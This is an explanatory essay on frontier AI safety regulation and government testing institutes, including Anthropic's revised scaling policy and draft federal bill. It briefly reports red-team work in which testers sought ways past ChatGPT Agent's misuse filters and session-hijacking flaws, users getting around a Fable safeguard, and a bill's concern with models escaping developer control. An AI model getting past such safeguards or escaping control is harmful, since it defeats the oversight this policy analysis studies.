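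The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models four further duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. The act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, which the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused and must show by other means that it complies with the act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for AI company staff, quotes EU guidelines under which companies outside the code may face more requests for information. For signatories, the code therefore works much like a standard that gives a presumption of conformity.

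California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law explicitly borrows from developers' own safety policies. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) finds that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting consistently enough to protect the public.

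New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, it had lost several of its stricter provisions and resembled California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The table below marks items as "copied" if company policies or the Seoul commitments already contained them, "added" if they are new or tighter, and "dropped" if the Seoul commitments or an earlier version of the same bill had included them.

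| Element | Company policies and Seoul (2023–24) | EU Code (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | Copied. Added: four risks that every signatory must cover | Copied. Added: a legal definition of catastrophic risk | Much as SB 53 |
| Evaluations | Each company tests its own models | Copied. Added: standards for testers' access, time and resources | Copied. Added: a published summary of results | As SB 53, but the framework needs more detail |
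| Security of weights | Each company promises protection | Copied. Added: a minimum, covering insiders and outside attackers other than states | Copied: the developer describes its practices and must follow them | Much as SB 53 |
| Outside review | Mostly optional | Added: required, with exceptions | Dropped: audits from 2030. The developer discloses any outside testing | Dropped: mandatory outside evaluation |
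| Incident reporting | No duty to tell a government | Added: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Added: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Added: 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Model too dangerous to release | Hold it back | Copied: proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Dropped, unless the developer's own framework promises it | Dropped from the final text |
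| Maximum penalty | None | Added, through the AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Added: $1 million per violation | Added: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The EU Code covers a wider range of risks, including harmful manipulation, and requires companies to report even a single death.

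The EU's penalties are also much larger than California's. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is $1.5 billion in the EU, while in California it equals about ten minutes of the company's revenue. California could impose several fines for several violations, but a company of that size would probably worry more about publicity.

The states added powers that a government has and a company lacks, such as collecting incident reports and fining a company that breaks its commitments. They left out the original idea's most important promise, to hold back a model until it is safe enough. The EU Code kept that promise, although each signatory still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

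### When a company weakens its own rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework that covers ten topics, publish it, and comply with it, but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Kodama and Chen point out that this makes the developer's own commitments legally binding. If the developer breaks one, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer also may not make materially false statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

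Under SB 53, the company that must obey a safety policy also decides when to revise it. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no test for the justification. This is unusual for a law that borrows private text. When Illinois incorporates the 2025 boiler code, for example, ASME can't change Illinois law by publishing a new edition.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. The new version turned some demanding security measures, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also removed a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The next threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

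Anthropic kept its existing protections and added new duties. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding.

Suppose that this policy had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53:

- On 23 February, the promise to pause is binding. If Anthropic trains a more capable model without the required safeguards, the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million.
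- On 24 February, Anthropic publishes the weaker policy and its reasons. The legal deadline for doing so is 26 March.
- On 25 February, Anthropic can do what it could not lawfully do two days earlier.

Even a case about conduct on 23 February might have failed. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards.

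SB 53 probably had even less effect on the revision, because Anthropic had written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented as the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic published it in December 2025 and was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The better-known policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could drop the pause without changing the document that bound it.

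A prosecutor might argue that both documents count as frameworks, because the statute broadly defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. But the law seems to let the company choose which document it will be legally accountable for. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this arrangement in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describing it as one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

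Companies have a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the legally binding one. If the state can fine a company for missing any target it publishes, the company will publish only targets it is sure to meet. A voluntary policy leaves room for more ambitious goals, but the public may mistake it for the binding one.

That had already happened before SB 53. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky hoped that backing out of a public safety standard would embarrass a company. He later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Replying on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy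 did bind the company.

Anthropic's reasons for the change deserve some weight. If one careful company pauses and the others continue, the overall risk may hardly fall. Under the old policy, Anthropic also had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, which could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. JPMorgan's traders faced a similar temptation when a new risk model halved their reported risk just after they had exceeded their limit. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the revision but came to prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

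That argument supports changing a voluntary promise, but it's a poor reason to let companies loosen a legal duty overnight. California could require companies to publish a weaker framework, say, 90 days before it takes effect, so that officials and the public have time to object. The EU already has a stronger check, because signatories must send each framework update to the Commission's AI Office and their duties under the AI Act stay the same however the framework changes.

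### The people behind the texts

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the EU Code. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on technical safeguards. He had publicly supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill, and became chair shortly after the governor vetoed it. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. Markus Anderljung, one of her vice-chairs, had helped describe the four-step path from informal good practice to law. Two other vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had helped set up or staff the British government's AI Safety Institute, and Zacherl had also worked at DeepMind.

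California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group's June 2025 report emphasised transparency, whistleblower protection and third-party testing. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the report and was also a vice-chair of the EU Code's group on transparency.

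Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then based SB 53 on the report. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

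So the expertise mostly reached lawmakers through advice. Unlike the audit board, California didn't need to recruit a staff of inspectors, because SB 53 gives officials little to inspect. They receive incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from models that companies use internally. That saves money, but it leaves the state with few people who could say a framework is inadequate.

CSIS finds a strong consensus across the nine frameworks it compared, and attributes it to the same companies, academics and civil society groups taking part in several places at once. Some of the groups had the same funders. The consensus is useful for a company that must comply in several places. Because the frameworks had overlapping contributors, their agreement is weaker evidence that the shared approach is right than agreement among nine independent texts would be.

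### Tested practice or the industry's ceiling

CSIS also concludes that the states' strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators might have sensibly chosen measures that companies had already tried, or companies might have been able to block anything they did not already accept. The two explanations have different implications for which proposals should have survived.

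California removed its audit requirement "to address opposition concerns", in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and New York removed outside evaluation after fierce opposition. Companies already had some experience of outside evaluation, since ARC Evals had examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. If legislators were choosing tested practice, some requirement of this kind should have had a good chance of surviving.

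Companies would not always accept as a legal duty what they had accepted voluntarily. They had already promised in Seoul to hold back a dangerous model, yet New York deleted a version of that promise from RAISE. Other changes in California had nothing to do with whether a practice worked. Amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and moved companies' assessments of their internal models out of public view.

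But industry did not get everything it wanted. Whistleblower protection and incident reporting became law in California, although neither was part of the Seoul commitments. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it secures its weights, which Anthropic's 2025 proposal to legislators did not require. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophe to more than 50 people. An earlier version had set it at more than 100, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

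Illinois is the clearest exception, and it shows that any limit on what AI laws require can change. Its SB 315, which had been approved by the time CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026, requires developers to use outside evaluators.

There are also too few cases to settle the question. Of the six state bills that CSIS compared, three had passed, one had failed and two were pending. The failed bill, SB 1047, was much broader than its successor. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* also describes a new state board and outside audits from 2028. One veto is not enough to show which of these provisions caused the bill to fail.

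Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and might create a false sense of security about smaller ones. He signed SB 53 even though it is open to the same objection, so his stated reason does little to explain why he treated the two bills differently.

It is also doubtful that companies had tested the practices that did become law well. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would formalise what many frontier developers already did. But the fact that developers already follow a practice shows only that it is feasible. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. In a separate rating of companies' risk management, the best company scored 34%.

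The evidence fits the idea of a ceiling on regulation better than the idea of tested practice, provided that "industry" isn't treated as a single bloc, since Anthropic supported a bill that business associations opposed. The ceiling came partly from advocates' guesses about what legislators would pass. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote as Anthropic's chief executive that measures such as transparency laws were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". If several supporters of regulation make that guess, they may create a ceiling without any company having to defend it.

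### Anthropic writes a federal bill

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for binding rules that went beyond transparency, Quartz (2026) reported. It wanted state laws to remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

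Much of the draft resembles the state laws. Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though the reports would go to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the department would also review each developer regularly. They would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

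Unlike SB 53, the draft would also let the government block a model. To do so, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

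Those numbers come from California's SB 53, where they determine which risks a company must write about. In the draft, they would help determine when the government can act. A high threshold does limited damage in a disclosure law, since a company can always disclose more, but in an emergency power it can leave officials without the authority to stop a serious danger they know about. OSHA's rules went wrong in a similar way when drafters gave legal force to words written for another purpose.

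The requirement that the risk be imminent may be even harder to meet. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 1% chance each year of helping someone kill 100,000 people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, far above the threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that no attack is imminent.

Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes several criticisms:

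- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer developers the least demanding audit at the lowest price.
- The judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. The draft does not mention the harm that might follow from leaving the model in use.
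- The bill would override SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, was "viscerally angry". Calvin thought that passing Anthropic's leaked bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who introduced RAISE, argued that the bill was weaker than Anthropic's own June proposal and so failed the company's test for overriding state law (thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

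In the same article, Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with going further than other leading developers. The draft would give evaluators better access to information than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, though Bullock judged the draft weaker overall. Hashim also praises its provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

Bullock adds that a president who disliked an AI company could abuse a broad power to shut down models. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The risk of abuse is a good reason to involve a judge, but it doesn't explain why the judge should weigh the downsides of acting and not those of waiting, or why the department should have no power to set standards for evaluators.

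Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down a model. He said that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, and that Anthropic was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. He also noted that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which even Mowshowitz considered a big improvement.

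Cimino defended requiring a meaningful legal standard for blocking a model and compared the process to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue afterwards. A short order that expires unless a judge renews it would meet much of Mowshowitz's concern and still limit political abuse.

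On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal law, including independent audits and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the plan would also let the government block models it considers unsafe. Amodei now wanted any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, and he did not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. His position on state laws is much closer to the critics' position than to the October draft.

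## AI evaluators who moved into government testing institutes

Company safety policies, and the laws based on them, depend on tests of what an AI model can do. In 2023 few people outside the AI companies and a handful of small non-profits knew how to run such tests. Britain and the United States each created a public institute to run them and hired some of the people who knew how. Neither institute can make a company hand over a model or fix one.

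### Britain recruits from the companies it tests

Britain's institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. The taskforce had almost no AI researchers at first, so it worked with outside evaluators, including ARC Evals, the non-profit that came up with the idea of frontier safety policies. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

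The UK institute's most senior technical recruits came from companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, one of the three researchers who had described the four-step path from informal good practice to law, came from OpenAI and is now chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had previously worked at OpenAI. In 2018, when the field was small, he and his OpenAI colleagues Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote a paper on training AI systems through debate. Christiano later took a similar job at the American institute, and Amodei now runs Anthropic, whose models the institutes test.

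The institute has advertised technical posts paying up to about £145,000 a year. That is high for the British civil service but far below what the leading AI companies pay, so the institute has to attract people who care about the work or want the experience.

The recruits also built Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which the institute released in 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, decides how the model may attempt them (for example, by typing commands on a sealed-off computer), and specifies how to score the results. Inspect then runs the tasks and records what the model did. Because the code is public, a company or another government can repeat the test. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about working at the American institute, Reich (2025) complained that each company invents its own exercise and calls it "red teaming". A common tool makes the results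 easier to compare, though it doesn't settle which dangers to test for.

Britain has spent much more on its AI testing institute than the United States has. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The American centre had about $15 million for the year, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. That implies just under $90 million for Britain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies about $80 million for Britain.

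### From a finding to a fix

The best evidence that the testing is useful comes from changes companies made afterwards. In 2025 OpenAI gave British evaluators access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and to some of the workings of its safeguards. The evaluators looked for ways to get past the filters against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to engineering fixes.

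The American centre tested the same product for security flaws. It found two that an attacker could combine with other techniques to take over a user's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

These accounts come from OpenAI, which had much more reason to describe findings it had dealt with than any it had ignored. Still, the fixes were real, and no law required them. A company usually wants to know about a flaw in its own product, especially if it can fix the flaw easily before anyone else finds it. A finding that would delay a release for three months is a harder test of a voluntary system.

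Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The British testers may be finding more, or some American findings may be classified or have been shared privately with the companies, so the published lists don't reliably show who did the better work.

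The British institute also has better connections within its own government. Leung advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became interim director. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Transformer gives no example of a ministerial decision that depended on one of the institute's tests, so its influence on government is less well supported than its influence on developers.

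### An American institute built on loans

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded the leading AI companies to promise that the government could test new models before release, and that November Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American institute to run the tests. Congress had neither authorised nor funded it. Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich said the Commerce Department paid for it with "couch change" left over in its budget.

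Reich and Paul Christiano joined on the same day in April 2024, when the institute had only a few employees. Christiano had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that housed ARC Evals. At the institute he became head of AI safety, responsible for developing its tests. The government acquired his methods by hiring him, whereas OSHA had adopted private standards without hiring the people who wrote them.

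Stanford seconded Reich to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and kept paying him, and he used his sabbatical to work in government full time. He joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything". Foreign colleagues found it bizarre that an outside organisation could pay for a federal employee.

In about nine months, Reich helped launch an international network of such institutes, with ten founding members. He left on 17 January 2025, days before the change of administration. He had seriously considered staying, but the institute's future was uncertain and he wanted the rest of his sabbatical for other projects. A loan like this gets an expert into government quickly and cheaply, but the expert's departure may depend on a university calendar and come when the agency most needs to keep its staff.

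The Trump administration kept the institute and most of its staff. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The president prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI".

### Agreements with five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in 2024 and later renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five as all the major American developers, although they do not include Meta, which also builds advanced models.

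By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, which let the centre measure the models' underlying abilities. A model that refuses to help design a weapon may still be able to do so, and a thief or a clever user might get past the refusal. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where the questions may be secret, and experts from other agencies take part.

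Reich thinks the companies had good reasons to agree. They could say that they weren't judging their own models, and a government test might help them in court if a model later caused a disaster. His colleagues worried about this because the centre tests for only a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and a clean result doesn't show whether a model is safe in ordinary use. They kept telling people that the institute did not certify models as safe, but a company benefits if people think it does, whether or not the company encourages that belief.

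The institutes' lack of legal power may also make companies more open with them. A developer will probably hesitate to hand over a model without its safeguards, and explain how those safeguards work, if the testers can fine it for what they find. This is a serious argument for keeping testers separate from regulators, but a less persuasive one for having nobody who must act on the test results.

### Three leaders between April and July

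In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. Burns moved across the country and gave up equity in Anthropic to take the job, which he held for four days.

The accounts differ on why. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a bitter dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account, that the department changed its mind while Burns was completing the formalities of joining. The department gave no reason, so the two accounts are compatible.

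Burns had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, so it would have been fair to ask whether he should judge its models or those of its competitors. Officials usually handle such conflicts by selling their shares and staying out of cases involving their old employer for a while. Burns had sold his shares, and he could have stayed out of those cases, though that would have been awkward for a director. If the reported reason is right, he lost the job over the government's quarrel with Anthropic, which no ethics rule could have resolved. His removal may discourage other researchers from giving up a fortune in shares for a government post.

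His replacement, Chris Fall, had spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. Before that he ran the Energy Department's Office of Science. He had no obvious tie to an AI developer.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). The department had not mentioned this when it praised his scientific leadership in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of the centre's parent agency, NIST, had also become the centre's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still didn't have one in November.

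### The June order gives the test to the NSA

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models reach it. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
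3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which may include operators of critical infrastructure.

The order explicitly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. It also does not mention the centre, although the centre was already testing models for the same ability. The Commerce Department advises through NIST on the design of the process, but the NSA director is not required to consult it about a particular model.

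Even that advisory role was added late. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the order with a draft that the White House rejected in May. The draft left Commerce out of the consultation and gave the government up to 90 days of access, though some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

At about the same time, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing assessments while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. White House officials had already made the centre take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued testing. Some people in the administration complained that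 the order had created a new group to do what the centre was already doing, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role.

The halt had at least one exception. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. A government may have sound security reasons for publishing the weaknesses of foreign models while keeping quiet about those of American ones, but readers will find it hard to treat its reports as neutral.

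The new process was even less open. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finished the framework in August but not released it. Officials had briefed invited companies in private. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Semafor that officials were building a "de facto licensing regime". In November the administration declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

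Some secrecy is justified, because a published test of hacking ability would help developers train their models to pass it and might also help attackers. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models reach it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as one that MITRE runs, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with experience of these agencies, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Using the centres would take time, which is scarce if the government has only 30 days, but it would allow independent checks without publishing the test.

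In October CNA relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political staff will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

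The second view has some merit, because the centre had little influence where it was. But a tester whose results reach only the White House has influence only if officials there want to hear them.

### What expertise achieves without authority

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model, with added safeguards. The government had tested it beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting Fable 5 and the related Mythos model to any foreign country or foreign national, and the company took both offline for everyone.

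Lutnick used a 2018 export control law in a way the department never had before. Specialists doubted that the law applied, since customers use these models over the internet and nobody exports them in the ordinary sense. Officials believed that users could get around one of Fable's safeguards and use the model to find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

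Approving a model and later blocking it can be consistent, since testers can't try everything in advance and the method of getting around the safeguard may have been new. Who weighed the evidence matters more. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall took part in technical meetings, but Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the outcome. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives Commerce Department teams a larger role, leading the technical talks that brought the models back, alongside the NSA, the Treasury and several White House offices. Even in that account, cabinet members and presidential advisers made the decisions.

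The government therefore had both expertise and power that month, but in different offices. It soon used that power again, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, as Semafor reported. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks. In July the White House started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of software flaws. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the centre was not among the participants.

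An institute without legal power can still influence events by telling developers about flaws, advising officials who have power, or publishing its findings. The British institute appears to do the first two reasonably well. The American centre can still tell developers about flaws, but officials can ignore its advice, and since June it has needed their permission to publish. These losses reinforce each other, because officials can much more easily ignore a report that nobody else has read.

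Giving the centre power to block models would fix this, but companies might then cooperate with it less. A more modest option would resemble the requirement that FERC give "due weight" to NERC's expertise. Congress could require any official who blocks or restricts a model to obtain the centre's written assessment first, explain any disagreement with it, and send both documents to the relevant committees, in secret if necessary. In an emergency, the assessment could follow within a week. Several bills would give the centre a permanent legal basis and more money, but officials could still ignore it.

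### Who pays the experts

The conflict-of-interest charge has two versions. The simpler one concerns people like Burns, Leung and Christiano, who once worked for companies that the institutes test, and the other concerns charitable money.

A Politico investigation found that Open Philanthropy, the foundation Holden Karnofsky co-founded, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Fortune, 2023). Many came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the foundation had given money to OpenAI. Critics argued that the fellows drew attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that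 would cost AI companies money sooner.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have an interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeats this criticism and includes Horizon's reply that the programme doesn't pursue particular policies or choose fellows for their opinions. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside" through staff on loan.

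The most detailed case is that of Ben Buchanan, who went from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to the Biden White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Buchanan then helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

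This is weak evidence that donors steered the policy. Anthropic defended the limits after Buchanan had worked on them, but many people with no stake in the company also supported them. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government repaid it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Stanford lent Reich free of charge. Two secondments under the same law can therefore create quite different obligations, and the public can't tell what they are unless the agency publishes the terms. Buchanan says that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also says that both parties have used the law to hire AI experts.

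The charge is stronger as a claim about whose views are heard, because a foundation that can choose which centres and fellowships to fund doesn't need to give anyone instructions. The Examiner itself accepts that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that this still gives the wishes of rich donors extra weight. Most of the field has some tie to Open Philanthropy. Reich sat on the board of GiveWell, the charity from which Open Philanthropy grew, and told a Berkeley audience that it was a good bet that any AI safety organisation in the area had the foundation's money. Transformer, the main source for the comparison between the two institutes, discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's name since November 2025.

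The reply is that few other people can do the work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes Horizon as an answer to the shortage of technical knowledge that left legislators struggling with social media and the gig economy. The shortage is worse in model testing, because the people who know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities mostly learned by working on such models, which only a few companies and non-profits could access until recently. The audit regulator faced the same problem when it hired inspectors from the big firms.

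That justifies hiring people with ties, but not relying on private donors to pay for them. Congress gave the American centre $10 million, a tenth of what one foundation gave one university centre in about three years. If the government paid for its own experts, much of the second charge would no longer apply.

### Recusal, divestment and cooling-off periods

America's general conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict, and they cover staff on loan as well as permanent employees. A criminal statute forbids officials to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of an outside employer or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. They can comply by staying out of the matter (recusal) or selling the asset (divestment), and the law lets them postpone the tax on a required sale. A separate ethics rule normally keeps new officials out of specific matters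 involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency decides it needs them.

Former US officials may never represent anyone before the government in a specific case they worked on, and senior ones may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. British civil servants may need permission to take an outside job after they leave, for up to two years in the most senior grades.

These rules deal better with past ties than with future ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester owns $2 million of shares in a developer, and that a harsh report would reduce their value by 2%. The report would cost the tester $40,000, and selling the shares first would remove that cost. But suppose the tester also has a 30% chance of a later job at the company that pays $1 million a year more than the government does, and that the harsh report would halve that chance. The lower chance would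 cost the tester an average of $150,000 in first-year pay alone. Selling the shares would not change this, and the duty to recuse applies only once the tester and the company start to negotiate.

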